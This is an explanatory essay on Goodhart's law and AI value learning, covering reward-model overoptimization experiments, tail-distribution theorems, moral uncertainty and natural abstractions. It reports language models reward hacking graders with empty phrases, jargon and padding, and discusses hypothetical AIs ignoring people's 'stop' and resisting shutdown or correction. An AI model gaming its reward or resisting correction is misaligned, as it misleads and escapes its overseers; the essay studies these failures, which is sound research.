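With up to eight answers to choose from, selection mostly replaces bad answers with c, the best one. Beyond eight, it increasingly picks d and e. The pattern is the same as in the one-in-a-million example, but the errors here are common enough to appear after a few dozen draws.

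Proxy B is wrong about the most common answer, so the true score falls from the start: choosing whichever of just two answers proxy B scores higher lowers the average true score from 0.31 to 0.18. Proxy B fails step 1 of the argument because it is wrong about familiar states, whereas proxy A passes a test on ordinary answers but fails under strong selection.

Wahi also used formulas to represent training and prompt rewriting. With proxy A, the training formula reached a true score of 0.67, then fell to 0.40 at the strongest setting. The prompt-rewriting formula could shift the probabilities in only one limited way, so it couldn't put all the probability on e, and it ended at 0.60. With proxy B, it ended at 0.04. Restricting an optimizer therefore helps if it can't reach the errors, but does little if the errors are already common. Real prompts may not behave like Wahi's formula, so the three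 methods can't be ranked in general from these numbers.

### Results with current language models

In the experiments by Gao and by Aouad and their colleagues, a neural network supplied the true score. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, avoided this weakness by using school mathematics problems with known answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for solutions that made a grading model likely to answer "Yes" to the question "Is the answer correct?" In the main experiment, the grader was the same model. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers. When training continued far beyond this, the reward kept rising, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

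Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with no single right answer, with GPT-4o-mini grading each answer against a checklist. They regularly had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either grader would not explain why one score rose while the other fell, although the stronger grader's mistakes might also have changed as the answers changed.

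*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar declines in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also described these results well, using GPT-4's judgments as the true score.

A legal experiment produced the most dramatic results, but it is the least informative about learned concepts because its proxy reward was built by hand. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. This proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

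The true reward stayed flat and hid this collapse because it gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. At the start, right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out, and by the end the model seldom answered. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The researchers capped responses at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and asked for the answer on the last line, but the score rewarded length beyond that cap. Much of the drop may have come from responses running out of space before reaching the answer. The study used one model and one training run, and its score resembles lines of code more than a learned concept of good legal reasoning.

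### Changing the reward model

Developers can average several reward models, so that an answer which fools one will score less well overall. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why this often helps and why it has limits. If J reward models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

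If the errors of four preference models are independent, averaging the models reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance only to 62.5%, and no number of models can bring it below half. Related data and similar designs tend to produce correlated errors.

Disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they share. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, they will all give a padded answer a high score. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't distinguish a shared error from a real difference in quality, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

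Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four different models, which made the reward smoother, but extended training still collapsed. The model being trained learned to produce empty forms of reasoning that most of the graders endorsed.

Rentschler and Roberts got better results with outside evidence, by including the correct answer in the grader's instructions for a small fraction of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined slightly at 1%. This is encouraging for mathematics, where correct answers are easy to obtain. But for a concept such as happiness in an extreme state, developers would need reliable examples from states that nobody has seen.

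Developers can also vary the reward during training. Yang and colleagues randomly ignored about a third to a half of the checklist at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on any one item. On scientific questions, a model trained with half of the items ignored still got worse, but more slowly, falling 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

Another option is to collect new judgments as the model's answers change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and proposes a reward model that adapts to the language model during training. Gao and colleagues estimated that retraining the reward model k times during optimization raises the final gold score by βd ln k, if the constants in their formula stay the same and the distances add up. Retraining offsets the losses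 that grow with distance, but not those from ordinary noise. It also requires people to judge the new answers correctly.

### From written answers to altered worlds

These experiments give fairly strong support to step 4 of the argument for written answers. Optimizing only for a high score repeatedly produced answers that scored higher than they deserved, even though good answers were available. The mathematics experiment is the best evidence, because it is clear which answers were right.

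The support for step 3 is more limited. Optimization moved models toward answers they had rarely written before, but the researchers chose how hard to optimize and could have stopped at the peak. Best-of-n also selects only from what the original model writes, so it can find rare answers but can't create new ones. These results don't show whether a capable AI would push its own concepts that far.

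The failures also had limited effects. A pothole is a poor answer to a riddle, but giving that answer doesn't change the world. An AI that acts could change the people whose happiness it is trying to raise, as Soares's first AI did with opiates, whereas a written answer can do that only if somebody reads it and is influenced by it. A grader in these experiments could also read the whole answer, but much of what matters about a state of the world is hidden. If the fitted curves are extended to very large d, the loss grows without limit, but that follows from the formulas, which no experiment has tested on altered worlds.

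*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) went slightly beyond text by training a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using a reward model that scored camera images. After training, the robot opened the correct drawer 10.2 percentage points more often, but it also opened the wrong one 10.9 points more often. On a real robot arm, the trained policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training. When the reward was instead based on the simulator's own record of the task, training raised success without a comparable rise in wrong drawers.

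The reward model gave wrong-drawer attempts an average score of 0.61, close to the average for successes (0.64) and far above the average for all attempts (0.32). Training therefore replaced many of the robot's aimless failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures. Gentler optimization only slowed this change. The researchers fixed the problem by changing the reward. After each attempt, they put the other drawers back in their original positions in the simulation and scored the resulting image, so opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the real arm.

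But the simulated robot already opened the wrong drawer in 14% of attempts before this training, so doing so was not an extreme state. Luo and colleagues could therefore predict the problem by scoring the robot's earlier failures, and their predictions held in all nine cases they checked. This method would miss a failure that appears only after strong optimization, because there would be no earlier example to score.

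## Whether a very accurate value model makes strong optimization safe

Luo and colleagues could repair their robot's reward because they could see its main flaw beforehand. Developers who can't see the flaws might hope to make the AI variable so accurate that an optimizer finds no serious errors to exploit. Whether that works depends on which states the variable is accurate about.

### Average accuracy and accuracy at the optimum

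As before, let H(s) be the human value of a state and A(s) the AI variable's score for it, both between 0 and 1. Developers usually measure *average accuracy*, which means the gap between A and H is small on average over some sample of states. *Accuracy in every state* means the gap is at most some small ε in every state the AI could bring about. *Accuracy at the optimum* requires a gap of at most ε in only two states, the highest-scoring state s* and the state b that is best for people.

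The one-in-a-million example had high average accuracy, and this gave no protection against a maximizer. Accuracy in every state does protect people, because

H(s*) ≥ A(s*) − ε ≥ A(b) − ε ≥ H(b) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because s* has the highest score, and the other two hold because the gap is at most ε. If ε is 0.01, a perfect maximizer of A produces a state at most 0.02 worse than the best possible one.

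The proof uses only the gaps at s* and b, so accuracy at those two states gives the same guarantee, even if the variable is badly wrong about everything else. But this condition is hard to check, because nobody knows which state is s* until a search finds it. Researchers can run that search for pictures and short texts, where a bad result does no harm.

### A harmful copy close to any value function

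*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how much an accuracy test can guarantee. In the paper's model, researchers train an agent, check that its value function is close enough to the human one, and then let it optimize the world.

They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting probability for each state and an amount of optimizing power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0, nothing changes. As k increases, the target's average value never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum, and the average approaches that maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which makes the probability of each state s proportional to

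p(s) × e^(kA(s)),

where p(s) is the starting probability. Cross and colleagues call an agent's value function *catastrophic* if every optimizer, from every starting point, ends up driving human value to the lowest level possible. This is a strict definition, since it leaves out functions that do harm only with some optimizers.

Their simplest example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two trains. The people in charge want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

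| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings. If a Boltzmann optimizer starts with all four equally likely, the average human value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 at k = 10 and to 0.006 at k = 50.

Misjudging a single setting is enough to make an agent catastrophic here, because people don't rate any setting as perfect. Ruling out such an agent requires an error rate below one divided by the number of settings. Each extra switch doubles that number, so a junction with 20 switches has over a million settings, and a test that allows one mistake in a million lets a catastrophic agent through. The requirement would be looser if people rated some settings as perfect. If letting both trains go straight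 were worth 1.0, a catastrophic agent would have to undervalue that setting as well as overvalue the crash, so it would get two of the four settings wrong in the two-switch case.

Cross and colleagues then considered a continuous world, in which a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The agent passes the test if, for states drawn from some probability density,

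P(|A(s) − H(s)| > α) < β.

They proved that for every continuous human value function that runs from 0 to 1, and for every α and β above zero, some catastrophic function passes the test. This function is a copy of the human function with a thin spike added at the state people value least, so that this state scores 1. The scores of the best states are lowered slightly so that they don't tie with the spike. However strict the test, a function with a thin enough spike will pass it, and a strong enough optimizer will end up at the spike.

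Testing the worst state directly would rule out functions that are catastrophic in the strict sense, but some functions that passed would still lead to states almost as bad.

Cross and colleagues stress that their proof shows only that such functions exist, not how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect most natural functions that pass a strong test to serve people well. To estimate the danger, someone would need to know how likely training is to produce each function.

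### The right values in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues' remaining result involves a more ordinary kind of mistake. Suppose human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness and the number of cats, and more of any attribute is always better. The agent also always prefers more of each attribute, but it trades them off at different rates.

Such an agent will end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can increase without another one falling. But Cross and colleagues proved that, when the possible states are bounded, every frontier state, even the one people like least, is the target of some agent of this kind. For example, a restaurant's AI that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction might spend its whole budget on huge quantities of food that nobody enjoys.

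The damage depends heavily on the shape of the frontier. Suppose people value 2x + y and the agent values x + 2y. If x and y compete for a fixed total of 1, the agent puts everything into y, and people get half of what they could have had. If the frontier is instead a quarter circle, the agent chooses a mix of x and y, and people get 80%. At one extreme, a single state might be best for every attribute, so the agent's wrong weights would do no harm. At the other, the worst state might lie on the frontier. Cross and colleagues regard both extremes as unnatural. One commenter on Arbital's entry speculated that an agent serving a friend's values by mistake would do fairly well, because friends have learned similar features and only weigh them differently. That guess fits the quarter circle but not the fixed total.

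Leaving an attribute out is more dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which maximizing an incomplete measure makes people worse off without limit. In the paper's model, every attribute uses some of a finite supply of resources, so the optimizer can score higher by moving resources from the attributes the measure omits to those it includes. It therefore pushes every omitted attribute down to its lowest possible level.

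Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees with this step but thinks it does not establish that the result is bad. Neth gives an example in which people value the sum of happiness x and beauty y, with

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,

and neither can fall below zero. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness ends up with x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. People who started with 3 of each are much worse off than before, but people who started with 2 of each have gained slightly. The losses are modest because beauty can't fall below zero. If it could fall to −10, the total would end up at about −5.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about unlimited losses requires such low floors. Neth also objects that their main condition excludes any value function with a limit to how bad things can get, although such functions can plainly suffer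 from the same problem.

Neth proposes a different condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some attribute missing from the measure is above its minimum today and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, optimizing the measure for long enough must leave people worse off than doing nothing. The condition seems realistic. A university department that counts publications can probably tolerate a small drop in the significance of each paper, but if its papers all became worthless, publishing more of them would not make up for it.

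A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* found the original theorem unsurprising because the model assumes that every gain involves a tradeoff, whereas in real life one improvement often makes another easier. That is true of many changes people make now, but it is less clear that it would stay true for an optimizer that had already made all the improvements that help everything at once.

### How large the rare errors are

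The harmful copies in these models have errors in especially damaging places. If errors are instead unrelated to how good a state is, the outcome depends on how large the rare, extreme errors get. Thomas and Kwa analyzed this case in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. They wrote the measure as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V, and modeled optimization as keeping only the options where U exceeds a threshold t.

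A distribution has a *heavy tail* if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve would predict, as with wealth but not height. In a normal distribution, which has a *light tail*, fewer than 1% of the values that lie at least 4 standard deviations above the mean also reach 5. If both V and X are normal, the most likely way to get a very high score is therefore a moderately high value plus a moderately large error. If both have heavy tails, a very high score is more likely to come from a single huge component than from two fairly large ones.

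Thomas and Kwa proved a result for each case, and both assume independence:

- If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit and a finite average, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] grows without limit as t rises.
- If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger technical sense), and the true value's tail is lighter by more than a factor proportional to t, then E[V | V + X ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average with no selection at all.

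They called the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader complained that being back where you started is hardly a catastrophe. One author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The author added that a superintelligence that put the world into a random state would also be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

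When the error is independent of the true value V, selection never does worse on average than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a follow-up post, gives a short proof. For any fixed error x, the condition V + x ≥ t only removes options with a low V, so it can't lower the average V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied similar cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization stops helping and *strong* when it does harm. In several of their examples, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The table below applies this setup to three kinds of error, each independent of the true value. All three have a standard deviation of about 0.015, so the score's correlation with the true value is 0.999 in every column. In the power-law column, the error is always at least 0.01 and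 exceeds any larger x with probability (0.01/x)^2.5.

| Options kept | Average value, normal error | Average value, exponential error | Average value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 150 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| Best 1 in 4,900 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.884 |
| Best 1 in 230,000 | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.641 |
| Best 1 in 28 million | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.522 |

With normal errors, stricter selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, it gives no further gain beyond the weak selection in the first row. With power-law errors, strict selection loses nearly all the earlier gain, and the chosen options average little more than the 0.5 expected from picking at random. A score of 10 must be almost entirely error, because the true value can't exceed 1. The best possible option needs an error of 9 to reach that score and the worst needs an error of 10, which is only slightly less common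 under this power law, so the score hardly helps tell them apart.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with heavy-tailed errors, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and value. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is roughly the top half, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The table shows that this rule is cautious, because selecting a smaller share is not counterproductive for some heavy-tailed scores.

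### When errors depend on value

Independence is a strong assumption, as Thomas and Kwa acknowledged. Ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder to judge, so the model's errors in judging them would also be larger. Dependence might help in a few cases. A mathematical proof, for example, can be both impressive and easy to check.

When a score's errors depend on the true value, light-tailed errors no longer guarantee a good result. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution. Ordinary options, with a value between −1 and 1, are scored with a normal error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. All other options are scored without error. If every option had the same error as the ordinary ones, stronger selection would keep finding better options without limit. But when the best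 and worst options are scored exactly, a very high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a lucky error than from an excellent option. Kwa and colleagues say that the average value of the selected options approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. A direct calculation gives 1, because options worth nearly 1 need slightly less luck to reach a high score. Both limits are within the ordinary range.

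The result can also be much worse than random choice. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the goal falls to its minimum, as their stricter definition of "strong" requires. The goal is never negative and averages 1, and options with a low goal tend to have large errors. In one version, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and keeping only options that score above 20 lowers the average goal to about 0.0025. The goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect if the error were independent of the goal.

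El-Mhamdi and Hoang described a measure whose error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a heavier tail where the goal's value is lower. As selection on this measure gets stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit. A developer who checked the average error and its variance separately for good and bad states would find nothing wrong.

They also simulated a simple recommendation system whose designers underestimate how much people's tastes will shift toward what they have already watched. Across 100,000 settings, estimated and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest estimated satisfaction, 61,099, had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best setting would have scored 56,539. The example resembles the feared case of an AI that changes the people it serves, but they consider it too simple to be compelling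 evidence.

There is limited evidence on which case real systems belong to. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores two reward models gave to random text and to text from a language model. The scores mostly seemed light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. A search for text with extremely high scores found only modest scores. This is reassuring, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a minute part of all possible text. Gao and colleagues had nonetheless found that quality fell under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on value, and that answers which exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to be bad.

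### A target the AI can learn perfectly

An AI could treat its own variable as an estimate that it should keep improving. Arbital's entry on Goodhart's Curse explains why this solves only part of the problem. It distinguishes three things:

- V is what people really value.
- T is the target that the designers formally gave the AI, in the hope that it means V.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

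As the AI learns more about the world, U gets closer to T. This learning doesn't move T closer to V, so a powerful optimizer will still seek out states that T rates above their value to people.

A common proposal for making AI cautious is to give it *moral uncertainty*, meaning that it considers several possible accounts of what is good and avoids actions that might be terrible under some of them. In Arbital's example, the designers define T in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure about T, so it treats people's behavior as evidence and listens when they tell it that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and works out T exactly. Giving people heroin turns out to satisfy T as the designers wrote it, because heroin is what brains maximally want.

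Suppose a plan to distribute heroin scores 100 under one reading of T and −1,000 under another, and the young AI gives each reading a 50% chance. The plan's expected score is −450, so the AI prefers almost anything else. Once the scan convinces it that the favorable reading is right, the expected score rises to 100 and it goes ahead. People who shout "stop!" no longer change its mind, because it already knows everything about the brain that T requires. The AI is never mistaken about its target. It avoided heroin at first because the error in T happened to involve something the AI was unsure about.

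If designers made the uncertainty permanent by choosing a target that even a superintelligence can't pin down, no evidence could settle what the target is, so people's protests wouldn't be evidence about it either. Designers could instead have the AI avoid anything that might be bad under a very wide range of values. The concern raised on Arbital is that such an AI might never act, and that its frustrated programmers would then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe. The AI could then exploit any flaw in their idea of "safe".

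A T that refers to people's own considered judgment would be better than one that refers to brain chemistry. This change makes the error in T smaller or moves it elsewhere, but it doesn't give the AI a way to notice the remaining error.

### Correcting for selection

An AI that reasons well about its own errors should do better than these models suggest. Suppose A(s) is its expectation of H(s) given all its evidence e, and its prior beliefs are accurate. The state it chooses, s*, depends only on e, so

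E[H(s*) | e] = A(s*).

On average, the chosen option is exactly as good as the AI expected, however many options it compared. This is the general form of the remedy for the optimizer's curse.

The power-law column in the table shows how much this can help. An agent with the same scores that also knew the distribution of errors would realize that the true value can't exceed 1, so it would treat a score of 10 as proof of a huge error. It would choose options that score about 1.01, which are worth 0.993 on average. Most of the damage in that column comes from taking the scores at face value.

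This is a good reply to the claim that optimizing an imperfect measure must end badly. But it holds only if the AI's prior is right about the states in question. A developer can test an AI's confidence against what happens in ordinary states, but even very good results don't show that its confidence is well placed in states that have never occurred. Better reasoning doesn't address the gap between T and V either, because an AI can be perfectly calibrated about the wrong target.

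### Whether training would produce such errors

Another reply is that neural networks tend to learn fairly simple functions, rather than random ones from among all those that fit the data. A copy of human values with a spike at the worst possible state takes longer to describe than the same copy without the spike. Cross and colleagues think it is natural to assume that training favors simplicity, but they don't think this assumption alone gives a probability of catastrophe. How simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and changing the language can make any given function as likely or unlikely as one wants.

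Simplicity seems a good defense against the literal spike in the proof, but a weaker one against errors that cover large regions of states, which can be just as hard to find by testing. In a world with 100 coordinates, a region that covers half the range of each one takes up only about 8 × 10^−31 of the whole. A developer who tested states at random would almost certainly never find it, yet a short rule could describe it. A simple rule can also be the wrong one. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) mention a program that had learned to associate insects with foliage and could fail to recognize them against other backgrounds. They argue that a preference for simplicity encourages such shortcuts.

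*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a small, natural error in which the measure gives a little credit to something that is useful only as a step toward the real goal. In its main example, reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that earns little. If the agent can average M/20 under the measure by staying at the intermediate step, it scores higher by staying there forever than by going on to the goal.

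For example, an AI might help people save for holidays. Each holiday is wonderful but short, and a long stretch of ordinary life follows it. If the AI counts a growing savings account as slightly good in itself, the best plan by its measure may be for people to keep saving and never travel. People make this mistake too, and it can happen without a strange hidden region in anyone's values.

### The case for a limit on optimization

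Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI systems. They begin with the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, their name for the belief that training produces a system that satisfies its training objective. This belief is almost certainly false, because a network can represent only some functions, its data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it reaches the best solution. The objective is also only a stand-in for what the developers want. Some gap between the system and their intentions is therefore unavoidable.

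Whether the gap is dangerous depends on the tails of its distribution. To measure them, developers would have to compare the system with their true goal in rare states, but they can't write that goal down. Maier and colleagues infer that no one can locate in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. They consider the harmful regime "a plausible default" because the gap can grow along any of the many dimensions that the objective leaves open. They add that a capable system would probably resist correction, so people might not be able to reverse course after passing that point. They suggest ending training early or restricting the model's size as possible limits on optimization.

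The weakest step in the argument is inferring that the tail of the error distribution is probably heavy because it is unknown. The supporting theorems cover particular families of distributions, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main results assume that errors are independent of value. Limiting optimization is also difficult in practice, because if no one can find the breaking point in advance, no one knows where to set the limit. A limit based on training time or model size may have little to do with how hard the finished system optimizes the world.

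Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which people let the system pursue the best measure they have, stop it when things start getting worse, and look for a better measure. They need only a rough sense of whether things are improving and don't have to know the breaking point. This could catch a decline like the one in Gao and colleagues' curves, which rose and then fell. It would work badly in the one-in-a-million example, because results keep improving until the optimizer finds an odd state, and by then the damage might be too great to undo. Neth adds that the method assumes the system will let people switch it off, and notes some evidence that current language models resist this, although it is unclear how much of that is role-play.

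## Whether natural abstractions hold in extreme states

Limits on optimization would matter less if an AI's concepts matched people's even in states that neither had seen. Wentworth, who posed the pointers problem, has given a reason to think many of the AI's concepts might. If the structure of the world favors certain concepts, a capable AI will form them for the same reasons people did, and nobody will have to teach it each concept's boundaries one example at a time.

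### Why different minds might form the same concepts

Wentworth stated the *natural abstraction hypothesis* in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system. Under this hypothesis, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same ones. A *natural abstraction* is a concept that many minds would form because it is a summary of this kind.

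The argument for natural abstractions is that noise and chaos destroy detail. If balls bounce around in a sealed box without losing energy, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's position grows with each collision, and before long an observer knows nothing useful about where any ball is. But the number of balls, their total energy and the size of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the box's state tomorrow will end up tracking those quantities, since no other information about today's box survives.

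*Alignment By Default* applies this to trees. Someone across a field can't detect any effect of the exact positions of a tree's cells, because the air in between obscures it. The concept "tree" omits those details and keeps whatever can be learned about other trees from one tree. Some neural networks trained only to predict data have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees.

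One commenter there thought that concepts depend on the learner's habits as well as on the world. Brains and image networks both favor patterns that recur and whose parts are close together, so neither is likely to form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part". Shared habits also help people guess what others mean. If a stranger who doesn't speak your language points to one power outlet and then another, you think they mean outlets, not places where one shouldn't put a screwdriver.

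### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalizes the idea. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two well-separated regions of gas in a sealed container. A latent variable L is a *natural latent* over these parts if it meets two conditions.

- *Mediation*: the parts are independent given L, so that once you know L, learning more about one part tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L).
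- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out L. In symbols, Ent(L | X₁) ≤ ε and Ent(L | X₂) ≤ ε for some small ε.

Here Ent is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about L. It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 bit when the answer is as uncertain as a fair coin toss.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions if the gas has settled down. A thermometer in either region gives nearly the same reading. Once the temperature is known, knowing how the molecules on the left move barely helps to predict how those on the right move. A description of every molecule on the left would meet the first condition perfectly but fail the second, because nobody could work it out from the right-hand region.

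Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may use different latents to explain them. Suppose also that each one's latent meets the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell proved that if the person's latent is redundant as well, then the AI's latent determines it. The two parts share nothing beyond what the AI's latent accounts for. Both parts reveal the person's latent, so it is among the things they share, and anyone who knew the AI's latent could work it out. With small errors in the conditions, the result becomes

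Ent(L_person | L_AI) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far the AI's latent falls short of mediation and ε_red how far the person's falls short of redundancy.

Redundancy is also necessary for this guarantee. The AI's latent could be a complete description of X₁ or of X₂, since either one trivially satisfies mediation. The person's latent can be worked out from the AI's in both cases only if it can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. Natural latents are therefore the only ones that a person can be sure of finding in any such AI.

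The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't provide one. An encrypted file determines the original document in the same sense, but it is useless without the key. The result also depends on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a room, so that the position of either one reveals which side. A physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, and then only the midpoint reveals the side. Physical influences travel through space, which is a reason to choose separate regions as the parts rather than arbitrary mixtures of them. This works well for gases, but it is less obvious what the parts should be for something like loyalty.

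### When selection breaks the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias (its chance of heads) is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Let L be the side that came up more often in the first batch. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, since the flips are independent once you know it. L is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about L is 0.058 bits.

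This figure comes from a rough calculation. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. About 6% of coins fall in that range, and for these the uncertainty is up to 1 bit. The theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about L.

Suppose a person judges which way a coin leans by the first batch, and an AI judges by the second. They agree on about 98% of coins. But suppose a casino that wants fair coins tests a vast number and keeps only those with a bias closest to one half. For these coins, the majority in one batch does not predict the majority in the other, so the person and the AI agree only about half the time. The redundancy error rises from 0.058 bits to about 1 bit, which raises the theorem's limit to about 2 bits. This limit is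 uninformative, because a yes-or-no answer never contains more than 1 bit.

The casino selected for fairness, and as a side effect the two ways of judging came to disagree. The disagreement does no harm here because a fair coin doesn't lean either way. But the example shows that the theorem's conditions can fail for selected coins even when they hold for unselected ones.

The theorem's errors are also averages, so they have the same weakness as average accuracy. If an AI's yes-or-no variable for happiness is wrong in only one state in a million, knowing it leaves an average uncertainty of at most 0.00002 bits about whether the person is happy. This is thousands of times smaller than the limit in the coin example, but it still gives no protection against an optimizer that seeks out the rare states. If both conditions held exactly, the guarantee would cover every state with any chance of occurring,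 but Wentworth and Lorell note that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate.

An extreme state doesn't always break the conditions. If someone compresses the gas until it is far hotter than any gas in nature, its two regions will settle again to a shared temperature, and an AI and a person would easily agree on what it was. But if a machine keeps one region hot and the other cold, a thermometer in one no longer reveals the temperature of the other. The compressed gas is in the more extreme state, but collisions still spread energy evenly through it. Whether a concept survives in an extreme state therefore depends on whether the process that made the parts share information still operates there.

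### Trees, happiness and honesty

In a tree, that process is growth. The leaves, wood and roots all came from one seed, so a botanist can recognize a tree from any of them. An AI that maximized the number of trees might produce some features of a tree without the others. If its variable tracked tree DNA, it might fill vats with tree cells, and if it tracked outlines, it might put up painted boards. Either variable could have matched people's judgments about trees in every forest on Earth. The AI might still plant acorns instead of filling vats because acorns take fewer resources, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

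Happiness is a more vulnerable concept than temperature. In ordinary life, people's feelings affect their faces, their sleep and the letters they write, so each of these is evidence of how they feel. Even then, these signs are much less reliable than thermometers, since people hide their misery from friends. If wires hold a face in a smile, the face no longer shows the feeling. Once the signs disagree, the theorem no longer determines which of them the AI's variable will follow.

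The reason minds form the concept of happiness also differs from the reason people care about it. According to the hypothesis, a concept keeps the information about a thing that helps predict what happens far from it. A person's happiness usually does this because it affects what they do and how they treat others. But the misery of a prisoner in one of Soares's guarded cells may affect nothing outside the cell. An AI would then have little need to track that misery to predict the rest of the world, even though it matters enormously to the prisoner.

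Wentworth's claim is narrower than many readers assumed. In a comment on *Alignment By Default*, he wrote that he was fairly confident the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which differ across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. An AI that shares the inputs could still weigh them wrongly, as the agents in Cross and colleagues' model did.

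The theory has few worked examples of concepts like these. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a 2026 blog post, criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, coins and trees as examples. They rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the debate about AI concerns such concepts. The post proposes test cases ranging from balls and a particular dog to monogamy and consciousness.

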